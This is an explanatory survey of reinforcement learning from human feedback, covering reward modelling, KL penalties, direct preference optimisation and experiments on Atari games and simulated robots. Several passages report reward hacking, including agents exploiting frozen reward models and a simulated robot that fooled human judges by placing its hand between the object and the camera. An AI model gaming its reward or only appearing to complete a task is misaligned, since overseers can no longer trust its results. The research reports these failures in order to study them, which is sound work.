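# The empirical track record of reinforcement learning from human feedback in games, robotics and language models

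## How a reward is learned from human comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training AI systems in which the reward, the number the system is trained to increase, comes from people's judgements instead of a programmer's formula. Usually a person compares two examples of behaviour and picks the better one. Researchers applied the method to Atari games and simulated robots in 2017, and it has since spread to physical robots and language models. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI announced that it had trained ChatGPT this way.

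RLHF is now one stage of a longer training process. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) divides what follows a language model's initial training on web text into three kinds of training: imitating good answers, learning from preferences (which includes RLHF), and practising on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems.

### Goals that are easier to recognise than to write down

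Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a known reward. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat, which at each step observes the room's temperature and turns the heater on or off. Its policy is the rule that maps observations to actions. A reward of 1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F, and 0 otherwise, defines the goal. A learning algorithm adjusts the policy by trial and error to collect more reward. In larger systems the policy is a neural network. For a language model, the observation is a prompt and the action is the text the model writes in reply.

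Many goals, unlike the thermostat's, don't fit in a line of code. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that is supposed to scramble an egg. Its reward would have to be a function of its sensor readings, but it isn't clear which one. A programmer can write an approximation, but then the policy learns whatever scores well under it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that gathered intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal, and agents that left a game early to avoid losing points. Behaviour that earns high reward by exploiting an error in the reward instead of doing the intended task is usually called reward hacking.

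Demonstrations work for teaching a machine many tasks, but a person can't easily steer a robot with many joints and a body unlike a human one. Kaufmann and colleagues add that a learner working from demonstrations struggles to outdo the demonstrator. Recognising good behaviour is easier than demonstrating it. Someone who could never do a backflip can still tell which of two attempts came closer. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a statistical survey also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make a similar point about text: people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

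### The training loop

In principle a person could watch the system and hand out the reward directly. The trouble is cost, because reinforcement learning with neural networks can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and somebody would have to grade all of it. Christiano and colleagues had people judge a small sample instead, covering less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment. A second neural network, the reward model, learned to predict those judgements and supplied the reward everywhere else. The loop runs like this:

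1. The policy acts, and the software records what it observed and what it did.
2. The software cuts pairs of segments out of the recording and shows them to a person. A segment is a short run of observations and actions, which the person sees as a video clip (one to two seconds long in the 2017 work). The person picks the better clip, calls them equal, or says that they can't be compared.
3. The reward model's parameters change to fit all the comparisons collected so far.
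4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains the policy to raise the reward model's score. The improved policy produces new behaviour, and the loop starts again.

In the 2017 system these steps ran at the same time, so the agent never had to wait for a person to answer. To choose which clips to show people, Christiano and colleagues fitted several reward models to different samples of the comparisons and picked the pairs on which those models disagreed most.

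Repeating the comparisons matters because a reward model learns from the behaviour people have judged, and a changing policy reaches situations that no early clip showed. Online feedback, meaning judgements collected throughout training on the policy's current behaviour, lets the reward model learn about these new situations. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected every comparison at the start, the reward model captured only part of the goal, and policies trained on it sometimes behaved bizarrely.

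Christiano and colleagues also chose to ask people for comparisons rather than marks out of ten, because people gave consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent scores. With a very short clip, people spent most of their time working out what was going on, but beyond a certain length, judging time grew roughly in proportion to the length of the clip. The researchers aimed for the shortest clip past that point.

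### From choices to numbers

A choice between two clips isn't yet a reward. The bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952 in which every item has a hidden strength and the stronger item wins more often, though not always. Write R(A) for the rewards that the reward model predicts at each step of segment A, added up over the whole segment, and R(B) for the same sum over segment B. Then the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

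P(A over B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))] = 1 / [1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B)))]

This probability is a logistic function of the difference between the two sums. Equal sums give 50%, a gap of 2 gives 88%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Elo ratings in chess use the same idea, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the higher-rated one wins.

To fit the reward model, the software compares these predictions with what people chose, using the cross-entropy loss. For one comparison it is

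loss = −[m(A) × log P(A over B) + m(B) × log P(B over A)]

where the logarithm is the natural one. If the person chose A, then m(A) is 1 and m(B) is 0; if the person chose B, it is the other way round; for a tie, both are one half. The software throws out pairs that the person couldn't compare. Training adjusts the reward model to make the total loss over all the comparisons as small as possible.

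Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 4 for clip A and 3 for clip B. The difference is 1, so the formula gives a 73% chance that the person prefers A. If the person chooses A, the loss is −log 0.73, or 0.31. If the person chooses B, the loss is 1.31, and the correction to the reward model is larger, raising the predicted rewards in B and lowering those in A. The person never says which moment in the clip decided the choice. That has to be inferred from many comparisons, in which similar moments appear alongside different ones.

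When the gap is 10, the formula puts the chance of someone choosing the worse clip at about one in 22,000, but people press the wrong key more often than that. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that 10% of answers are random. In the example, the predicted preference for A becomes 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 71%. The adjustment has little effect on close pairs but a large one on lopsided pairs, because it caps the prediction at 95%. A single careless answer can then add at most about 3 units to the loss, whereas without the adjustment it would add 10 at a gap of 10.

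The formula's prediction depends only on the difference in reward, so adding the same amount to both sums changes nothing. As Liu and colleagues put it, comparisons can identify only relative rewards. A score of 2 from a reward model is meaningful only relative to other scores, which is why researchers rescale the scores to a fixed average before using them. The formula also assumes that people choose in a particular way, and whether they do is an empirical question.

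### Language models and the penalty on drift

The same machinery carries over to text with a few changes. In Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the starting point was a language model that had already learned to imitate human-written summaries. A model trained only by such imitation also serves as the supervised baseline, the thing RLHF has to beat. To make the reward model, the researchers took a copy of the imitating model and added a layer that outputs a single number. That number scores the whole summary. There is no sum over steps, and the loss for one comparison becomes

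loss = −log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))))]

where x is the prompt and r is the score. The people doing the judging compare answers to the same prompt, so the data don't fix how scores for one prompt relate to scores for another.

According to Lambert, a game agent's action also changes what it sees next, whereas in the usual language set-up each prompt comes from a fixed collection and one complete answer is the whole episode. People can also compare more than two answers at a time. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) showed people four, to spread the effort of reading the prompt over more answers. The denominator of their formula therefore had four exponentials instead of two.

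The language model also starts out competent, which the game agent did not, and training can destroy that competence. So the policy's reward includes a penalty for moving away from the model it started as:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β × log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability that the policy being trained gives it, π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model, and β is a number the researchers choose. If the policy is ten times as likely as the starting model to write an answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with β at 0.1 the answer loses 0.23 points of reward. An answer that has become less likely gets a small bonus. The average of the logarithm over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from the starting model's.

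Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy exploring, since otherwise the policy might collapse into repeating one kind of high-scoring answer. It also keeps the policy's outputs close to the kind of text on which the reward model was trained, since its scores may be worthless on other text. The danger is over-optimisation, in which the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure falls. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on the penalty to keep text coherent and on topic in their style experiments, where people judged only style.

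How much work β does becomes clear from the mathematics. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from a known result: the policy that best trades reward against the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to

π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

If the starting model was equally likely to write two answers and the reward model scores one of them a point higher, the best policy writes the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. The effect is the same if the reward model is wrong about that one-point advantage, so choosing a lower β means trusting the reward model more.

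Training usually approaches this ideal policy using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. There are two common alternatives.

Best-of-n sampling uses the reward model without changing the policy. The model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) used this method in *WebGPT*, a system that answers questions by browsing the web. The method shifts the outputs only a limited distance. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence from the original policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 1.8 for n = 16.

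Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives the reward as β × log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, so the Bradley–Terry loss becomes a function of the policy alone.

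### What came before, and what the 2017 work scaled up

Researchers were learning rewards from people before 2017. In Knox and Stone (2009), *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, a trainer watches an agent and presses one key for approval and another for disapproval. Their framework, TAMER, fits a model of those signals, and the agent then takes whichever action has the highest predicted approval. It doesn't plan for later reward because, they argue, the trainer has already considered the long-term effects of each action. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines on average. Algorithms that searched over policies without a human trainer cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but only after hundreds or thousands of games.

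Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012), in *APRIL*, replaced approval with ranking. Their motivating case was robot swarms, where an expert knows what the swarm should do but can neither write a reward for a single robot nor demonstrate its part. The machine shows a behaviour, the expert ranks it against the best one so far, and the machine updates its estimate of what the expert values before trying again. A couple of dozen rankings were enough for two small simulated problems, getting a car up a hill and dosing a cancer treatment. In the same year, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, used comparisons between short clips, as later work did. But the comparisons came from a program that already knew the desired policy, so the experiments couldn't show how well the method works with real people.

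Christiano and colleagues say they follow the same basic approach as Akrour and colleagues and gather comparisons much as Wilson and colleagues did, but they worked at a larger scale. Akrour's group studied small discrete problems, or continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, and could treat the reward as a weighted sum of hand-coded features. The 2017 system used neural networks for both policy and reward, and was applied to simulated bodies with dozens of degrees of freedom and to Atari games with no hand-coded features. It needed about a hundred times as many comparisons but less than ten times as much human time, because people judged short clips instead of whole runs.

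### Four yardsticks for success

A policy can score well on a reward model that predicts people's choices and still not do what people wanted. Researchers have used four measures from outside the training loop to check whether it does.

Games and simulators often have a true reward, such as game points, which researchers can hide from the learner and use only to measure the result. They can also have a program, instead of a person, answer the comparisons using the true reward. These synthetic labels help researchers separate the algorithm's faults from the judges' faults. A hidden score may not show how well the method works on goals that nobody can program, which are the goals that need human feedback in the first place.

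When a task has no score, researchers ask people to compare the trained system's output with that of a supervised baseline or a human writer. These judges can overlook things or fail to check them. Ziegler and colleagues also warn that if the same people train and grade a system, a good grade may show only that the system has adapted to their habits.

Researchers can check some answers against known facts to see whether the answers people approve of are also true. This check doesn't cover qualities that can't be compared with facts, such as tact and clarity, or questions whose answers nobody yet knows.

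Deployment exposes a model to a wider variety of real users and requests than any test set. But companies change many things about a product at once, so deployment seldom isolates the effect of RLHF. Harms that users don't recognise or report can also go unnoticed.

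## Atari games and simulated robots with the score hidden

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on seven Atari games and eight simulated robot tasks. Each had a true reward that they could hide from the learner and use to measure its progress.

### Removing the clues

Atari games show the score on the screen, and a neural network that takes the screen image as input could learn to read it. The researchers therefore blacked out the score. In BeamRider, a space shooter, they also covered the count of enemy ships, and in Enduro, a racing game, they covered the speedometer.

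The end of an episode can also give an agent information about the task. A simulator normally restarts when the robot falls over, and an Atari game stops when the player has no lives left. An agent that earns reward only while an episode lasts could learn from the restarts alone that falling is bad. So the researchers let each robot's episode continue after a fall and added a penalty to the hidden score instead. They gave the Atari agents no signal when a life or a game ended. They also removed the robots' usual penalty for large forces at the joints, since a person watching a video can't see those forces.

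Most of the judges were contractors with no knowledge of the algorithm. They read a sentence or two about each task, and they played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it. They then watched pairs of clips and picked the one in which better things happened. They were told to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, including how many lives it had left. Comparisons took three to five seconds on average, so each task required between 30 minutes and five hours of human time.

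Each task also had two controls, one in which the agent trained on synthetic labels and one in which it trained directly on the true reward, as in ordinary reinforcement learning. If the agent does worse with synthetic labels than with the true reward, the learning method is probably the cause.

### Near parity on the robots

The robots were simple jointed bodies in a physics simulator: a one-legged hopper, a walker, a swimmer, a running half-cheetah, a four-legged "ant", an arm reaching for a dot, and two pole-balancing carts. With 700 comparisons per task, Christiano and colleagues nearly matched the results of training on the true reward in all eight tasks. Training on the learned reward was less stable, but the average result was about the same. Depending on the task, human labels ranged from half as effective as synthetic labels to equally effective.

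The ant was an exception in that human labels clearly beat synthetic ones. Contractors were told to judge the robot first on standing upright and then on speed, which seems to have steered the agent towards a good gait early on. The hidden score also included a bonus for staying upright, but it helped less.

These tasks were easy in one respect, because their true rewards are short formulas in distances, positions and velocities. The researchers acknowledged that a much simpler reward model could have learned them.

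### Mixed results on Atari

For the Atari games, the reward model had to work from images, and contractors made 5,500 comparisons per game. The researchers estimated that 5,000 labels cost only about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day of computing.

On BeamRider and Pong, agents trained with 3,300 synthetic labels matched or came close to those trained on the true reward. On Seaquest and Qbert, agents trained with synthetic labels got near the same level but took longer. On Space Invaders and Breakout, they never matched agents trained on the true reward, although they often cleared the first level of Space Invaders and reached 20 points on Breakout, or 50 with enough labels. Human labels usually worked as well as the same number of synthetic labels or slightly worse, and often about as well as 40% fewer synthetic labels.

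Training on human labels clearly failed in Qbert, where the agent never got past the first level. Synthetic labels had worked, so Christiano and colleagues suspected that people found such short clips of the game confusing. Three of the researchers, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017), wrote more bluntly in a blog post, *Learning through human feedback*, that the system "failed to work at all" in Qbert and Breakout.

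In Enduro, however, the agent trained on the contractors' feedback outscored the one trained on the true reward. The player scores by overtaking cars. An untrained agent pressing buttons at random hardly ever does this, so it learns little from the score, but the contractors tended to reward any progress towards overtaking.

That comparison overstates the benefit of human labels, because the true-reward agent used A3C, an algorithm that explores badly in Enduro. DQN, another standard algorithm, reached a similar level to the human-label agent using the score alone. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, later combined DQN with synthetic labels and scored about 1,600 on Enduro, where the 2017 system with synthetic labels had scored 0. On BeamRider, switching to DQN lowered the score from 10,000 to 3,000. A game score therefore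 depends on both the reward model and the reinforcement learning algorithm, and a low score doesn't show which of them failed.

Chance also matters. Each human-label curve in the 2017 work, including the failure on Qbert and the success on Enduro, came from a single training run, whereas the other curves averaged five runs on the robots and three on Atari. Rahtz (2018) rebuilt the system as a side project and reported in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* that, on the simplest test, moving a dot to the centre of a square, settings that had worked before succeeded in only one of three repeats. That was a different implementation on a toy task, but it is a good reason not to read much into small differences between runs.

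The human labels had other irregularities. One of the researchers labelled the half-cheetah and the reaching arm because time was short, and a contractor labelling the hopper strayed from the schedule, which made the hopper's curve uneven. The robot results are more reliable than the Atari results, because they showed near parity across eight tasks and repeated runs with synthetic labels showed the same.

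### How a learned reward can beat the real one

With 1,400 synthetic labels, the robots did slightly better than agents trained on the true reward, even though the labels came from that same reward. A reviewer whose comments NIPS (2017) published with the paper called this highly unexpected and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

Christiano and colleagues suggested reward shaping as an explanation, meaning extra reward along the way that makes a goal easier to learn. A reward model gives credit to whatever usually comes before high reward, so the agent gets useful feedback earlier. In the conference version of the paper, they added two more mundane possible explanations, a change in the relative scale of the rewards and a training bonus that encourages varied actions. They ran no experiment to separate the three.

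With human labels there is a further possibility, which another reviewer raised: people may judge a clip partly by the situation it leads to. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, turned this idea into a formula. The regret of a clip is the amount of reward that its actions threw away compared with the best possible play. In a task without chance events it is

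regret(A) = V(start) − [reward during A + V(end)]

where V is the total reward that a perfect player could still collect from a given situation.

A robot might lose one point per step until it reaches a goal. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the Bradley–Terry model, applied to summed rewards, predicts a 50:50 split. But the first clip has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4, because the robot wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. Applying the same logistic function to the difference in regret gives a predicted 98% chance of preferring the first clip. Knox and colleagues collected human comparisons in a grid world and found that regret predicted them better than summed reward did. Rewards fitted on the assumption that preferences follow regret also produced better policies.

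Most software still assumes that people judge by summed rewards. In a follow-up paper, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens if people actually judge by regret. The reward model then approximates how much worse each action is than the best one available. With a perfect fit, the best action in every situation gets 0 and every worse action gets a negative number. This reward is so strongly shaped that the agent can act well by looking only at the next reward, without planning ahead.

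This may help explain the human-label results on Enduro and the ant, although nobody tested it on them. It can't explain the 1,400-label result, because the program there used summed reward. The program and the person may use different standards, so synthetic labels can differ from human labels even when the person makes no mistakes. For that reason, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses simulated labels based on regret.

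### Backflips and other goals without a score

Christiano and colleagues also tried three goals that have no score. They used 900 comparisons to teach the hopper to do backflips, landing upright each time, and 800 to teach the half-cheetah to move forward on one leg. In Enduro, they used about 1,300 to teach an agent to keep level with other cars instead of overtaking them. The agent did this much of the time, though changes in the background disrupted this behavior.

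Teaching the backflip took less than an hour of human time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the researchers also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand. That reward also produced a backflip, but a much less elegant one than the flip learned from human feedback.

The evidence here is weaker than for the games. The researchers gave the feedback themselves, and the only check on the result was to watch the videos. The backflip videos are fairly convincing because a backflip is hard to mistake for anything else, but other tasks are harder to judge by eye. OpenAI described a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping the object. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to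 the scene to help people judge depth. A hidden score for grasping would have revealed the failure even if nobody had noticed it in the video.

### Which parts of the method mattered

The researchers also tested the method by removing or replacing one component at a time. They used synthetic labels throughout, so these tests provide evidence about the algorithm but little about people.

Performance on the robot tasks dropped sharply when the program compared single moments instead of short clips. In another test, the program reported each clip's exact total reward, and the reward model learned to predict those totals. Although a total carries more information than a choice, comparisons worked much better on the robot tasks, probably because the totals varied so widely in size that they were hard to fit. On Atari, where the researchers had reduced each reward to little more than its sign,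 neither approach was consistently better.

In some tasks, choosing the pairs on which several reward models disagreed worked worse than choosing pairs at random. Ibarz and colleagues later dropped this method because it slowed training without improving the results.

Collecting all the comparisons at the start of training caused the most striking failure. On Pong, this sometimes produced an agent that had learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, so it repeated the same sequence of shots in endless rallies. Early clips come from an agent that misses often and rarely scores, which may be why the agent didn't learn to win points. With online feedback, a person would see the endless rallies and could rate them lower.

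### Demonstrations as a head start

Comparisons can only teach an agent about things it sometimes does. In Montezuma's Revenge, a player has to cross a room full of traps before earning any points, and an untrained agent never gets that far. The labelling program compares clips by their points, so it rates two clips without points as equal.

Ibarz and colleagues first trained their agent to imitate recordings of an expert game tester. The agent then trained against a reward model with online feedback, while continuing to learn from the tester's play. They used six games from the 2017 study and three that are hard to explore (Montezuma's Revenge, Hero and Private Eye). The full schedule had 6,800 labels, or about nine hours of work at their rate of 750 an hour. The shortest had about 1,100. Most runs used synthetic labels.

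Without demonstrations, agents trained on comparisons made no progress on Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye. On Qbert, an agent trained with demonstrations and 1,100 labels did better than one trained with 6,800 labels and no demonstrations. The researchers reported that adding only about 1,000 comparisons to demonstrations beat imitation alone in seven of nine games. With more labels, it did so in every game except Private Eye, where comparisons made the agent worse unless the program also added labels that ranked the tester's clips above the agent's early ones.

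The next table compares the tester's average score with the scores of two agents given the demonstrations. One learned its reward from the full schedule of synthetic labels, including the automatic ones, and the other received the true reward.

| Game | Human tester | Agent with learned reward | Agent with true reward |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BeamRider | 16,204 | 4,100 | 5,170 |
| Breakout | 38 | 85 | 310 |
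| Enduro | 641 | 1,200 | 1,930 |
| Hero | 71,023 | 35,000 | 106,000 |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 33,220 | 3,000 | 4,640 |
| Pong | −8 | 19 | 11 |
| Private Eye | 72,415 | 52,000 | 42,500 |
| Qbert | 89,210 | 14,000 | 21,800 |
| Seaquest | 74,374 | 500 | 12,400 |

Ibarz and colleagues claim superhuman performance on Pong and Enduro, based on a comparison with this one tester, who lost at Pong by an average of eight points. The agent's average on Breakout was also above the tester's, but scores there varied a lot between runs and the researchers don't count it. The tester did much better than the agent in the other six games. The agent trained on the learned reward outscored the one trained on the true reward in Pong and Private Eye and did worse in every other game, although the true-reward agent saw the score at every step and the other had labels on less than 1% of its experience.

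In Seaquest, the agent never learned to surface its submarine for air. The end-of-game signal had been removed along with the score, so running out of air brought only a small penalty, and the extra time spent shooting enemies was worth more. Comparisons also don't show how much better one clip is than another. A clip worth 10 points loses to one worth 11 just as it loses to one worth 100, so the reward model could not easily learn that bringing divers to the surface was worth far more than shooting another fish.

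### Where people taught worse than a program

Ibarz and colleagues repeated the experiment with contractors instead of the program providing the labels. The human labels did about as well as the synthetic ones in most games and better on BeamRider, but they did clearly worse on Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. To find out why, the researchers plotted the reward model's predictions against the true reward for each game.

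In Pong and Breakout, the contractors cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring. That is a sensible way to judge a clip of under two seconds, in which often nothing else happens. But the reward model gave a reward for every hit, and the agent adds up rewards over a whole game. The agent could therefore sometimes gain by letting the ball drop, because the restart offered an easy hit.

In Montezuma's Revenge, the contractors marked clips down when the character died, although the game's score doesn't punish death, and the agent learned to do very little. They also favoured clips in which the agent seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This made certain spots rewarding in themselves, and the agent got stuck in them, repeating the same useless movements. Rewarding partial progress had worked for the people judging Enduro in 2017.

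Labeling errors were also part of the problem. The contractors got 5% to 10% of their answers wrong. When the researchers added errors to the synthetic labels at various rates, error rates in that range made little difference in most games but substantially hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and each informative label matters more.

Some of these gaps reflect disagreements about the goal, and in those cases the hidden score takes the side of the game's designers. For example, a person may want the character to stay alive, which the designers didn't include in the score. But nobody wanted an agent that stands about or drops the ball on purpose. The contractors' judgements of single clips were mostly reasonable, and combining them caused the problems. As in 2017, each human-label result came from a single run, so the sizes of the gaps are uncertain even where the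 cause is clear.

Agents have since done much better on some of these games with human labels. In *OPRIDE*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had 15 people with gaming experience each make 50 comparisons per game, and the resulting agent scored about 13,500 on Qbert and 257 on Breakout. It learned from a fixed collection of recorded play, so it didn't have to discover good moves for itself, and its scores aren't directly comparable with those from 2017 and 2018. The researchers didn't repeat the Atari test with synthetic labels, so it's unclear how much the human errors lowered the scores.

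### Freezing the reward model

A reward model that has learned the goal of a game should be able to train a new player. Ibarz and colleagues tested this by freezing the reward model from the best run on each game and training a new agent on it with no further feedback. The new agent seemed to have an advantage, since its reward model was already finished when training began.

It did not do significantly better than the original agent in any game, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The learning curves for those three games show that the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. The agents had found behaviour that the reward model rewarded too highly and were repeating it. One weakness was that the learned reward followed the true reward well over long stretches of play, but over a second or two it could come slightly early or late. In some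 games, this let an agent collect the learned reward without earning the points.

The researchers picked the best of several runs for this test, and only the conditions with synthetic labels had more than one run. The comparisons used to train these reward models therefore came from a program that read the score and made no mistakes, so careless labelling can't be the explanation.

The researchers reply that their method never freezes the reward model. With online feedback, an agent that starts exploiting a loophole soon fills its clips with the exploit, the annotator marks those clips down, and the reward model learns to stop rewarding it. They found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback had stopped. Even with online feedback, they saw the score dip for a while as predicted reward rose, especially when labels were noisy, but it recovered.

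The Atari results support the claim that online feedback corrects exploits of the reward model when the annotator is reliable. A program that reads the score catches every exploit that lowers it, but a human annotator has to notice the exploit, and the people watching the grasping robot at first did not. Online feedback also protects only the agent being trained, so the final reward model may still be unsafe to use on anything else. The same problem arises with language models, which are often trained against a fixed reward model.

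In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested how well frozen reward models train new agents from scratch. Using synthetic labels on the half-cheetah, they varied how long the original agent trained while keeping the number of comparisons the same. With more training, the original agent ran better, but new agents trained on its reward model did worse. This is probably because a well-trained agent supplies clips of almost nothing but good running, so the reward model has little data for guiding a new agent out of its early stumbling. In a small grid world, averaging five reward models eliminated these failures because individual models' large overestimates tended to cancel out.

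Frozen rewards can sometimes train new agents well. In *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024), new agents trained on frozen rewards usually did slightly worse than the originals on a simulated walker, but sometimes did better on a four-legged robot. A high score for the original agent doesn't show whether the frozen reward can train a new one. McKinney and colleagues argue that testing a method only on the original agent shows that it can learn a policy, and that calling it reward learning requires training a second agent from scratch.

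## Simulated-robot benchmarks and their control conditions

After 2018, much of the research on learned rewards for simulated robots aimed to use fewer labels and no demonstrations. Two collections of tasks became standard. The DeepMind Control Suite has jointed bodies that walk and run, and Meta-World has a robot arm that opens doors, presses buttons and pushes objects. Both come with a true reward, so researchers usually use a program to label the data.

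### Explore first, relabel later

Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, went after two kinds of waste in the 2017 system. An untrained agent moves at random, so the first clips look much alike and the answers teach the reward model little. The 2017 system also used algorithms that learn from recent experience and then throw it away, so the agent had to keep producing more. PEBBLE changes both:

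1. Before any feedback, the agent explores. Its only reward is the logarithm of the distance between its present state and one of the nearest states in its memory, so it gains by reaching unfamiliar positions and postures.
2. The teacher compares clips from this more varied experience, and the reward model fits the answers. By default, PEBBLE asks about pairs for which the predicted preference is closest to 50:50.
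3. The software goes back through everything in the agent's memory and replaces each old reward with the new model's prediction.
4. An algorithm that can learn from old experience, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains the policy on the relabelled memory. Then the loop returns to step 2.

The third step matters because the reward model keeps changing. Suppose an early model gave a reward of 0.8 to a moment when the robot was toppling forwards, because the robot was moving fast, and a later model gives the same moment −0.3. Without relabelling, the memory would contain conflicting rewards for the same kind of fall, and the agent would learn from both.

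With 1,400 synthetic labels per task, PEBBLE matched SAC trained on the true reward on simulations of a running cheetah, a two-legged walker and a four-legged robot. The researchers also rebuilt the 2017 method with PPO, and it fell short of PPO trained on the true reward even with up to 2,100 labels. Comparing each method with its own true-reward version is fairer than comparing the two methods directly, because SAC needs less experience than PPO whatever the reward.

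PEBBLE also matched the true reward on six Meta-World tasks, but with more labels. The researchers tried 2,500 to 10,000 labels on four of the tasks, and 25,000 or 50,000 on the other two, opening a drawer and sweeping an object into a hole. At the 2018 Atari work's rate of 750 labels an hour, a person would take about 67 hours to provide 50,000 labels.

When the researchers added the two changes one at a time on the four-legged robot, relabelling improved the result a lot and exploration improved it further. Exploration also helped the PPO version on two of the three walking and running tasks.

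The researchers then gave feedback themselves, for at most an hour per behaviour. They taught a hopper to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, where the 2017 work had used 900, and the four-legged robot to wave a leg with 200. They also found that a walker trained on the benchmark's own reward earned the maximum score while walking on one leg. After 200 human comparisons it used both legs, an improvement the hidden score couldn't reflect because the one-legged walk had already earned the maximum. The evidence is a set of videos, as it was for the backflips in 2017.

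### Asking about clips that differ

*SENIOR* (Ni, Lu and colleagues, 2025) cuts the number of labels further. It requests labels for pairs of clips in which the robot's hand moves a good deal, and in different directions. A clip of an arm hovering in one place may leave the reward model very uncertain, but labelling it provides little information about the task. SENIOR also gives the agent a bonus for going to places that it has rarely visited and that seem to be preferred in the comparisons.

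The researchers tested SENIOR on six Meta-World tasks, using 250 synthetic labels on four of them and 1,000 on the other two. With those numbers of labels, PEBBLE's average success rate was 53%. Adding SENIOR to PEBBLE raised the average to 86%, and adding it to another method, Meta-Reward-Net, gave 97%. On the door-locking task, the Meta-Reward-Net version came close to 100% with 250 labels, while competing methods needed 1,000 or more.

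Part of the case for SENIOR is that people find such pairs easier to judge. These experiments can't confirm that, because a program labeled the pairs using the true reward, so their difficulty for a person made no difference. The measured gains must have come from more informative comparisons and better exploration, and any reduction in human effort or error would be in addition to them.

### Teachers that make mistakes

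*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) includes a simulated teacher that always picks the clip with more reward, along with five worse ones. One of the five gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Another chooses at random with the probabilities of the Bradley–Terry model, so it often gets close pairs wrong. A short-sighted teacher multiplies each step's reward by 0.9 for every step that follows it in the clip, so the first step of a 50-step clip has about 0.6% of the weight of the last. The fourth skips pairs in which neither clip is good, and the fifth labels similar clips as equal.

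The researchers ran PEBBLE and the rebuilt 2017 method on two walking tasks and two arm tasks, ten times each. Both did fairly well when the labels were correct. On the four-legged robot, the teachers that skipped pairs or declared ties were more useful than the teacher that always picked a winner. Both methods, however, often did badly with the teachers that gave wrong answers. In the 2018 Atari experiments, error rates of 5% to 10% had made little difference in most games, so tolerance of errors on one benchmark doesn't carry over to another.

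The result for the random teacher is more troubling. Its mistakes follow the Bradley–Terry model, which is also used to fit the reward model, so they should average out with enough labels. They often didn't with the number of labels used in these tests. A version of the 2017 adjustment, which treats a tenth of the answers as random, helped only slightly.

Errors can also come from particular people. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, simulated four teachers, one of whom systematically favoured the worse clip. On the task of sweeping an object into a hole, that was enough to keep PEBBLE's success rate near zero. Their remedy gives each teacher a trust value t, which the software learns along with the reward:

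P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−t × (R(A) − R(B)))]

If clip A's reward is 2 higher, a teacher with t = 1 should choose it 88% of the time, a teacher with t = 0 half the time, and a teacher with t = −1 only 12% of the time. The software can therefore learn from a teacher whose preferences are reversed by flipping the answers. With this change, the success rate reached about 85%, compared with 100% for training on the true reward.

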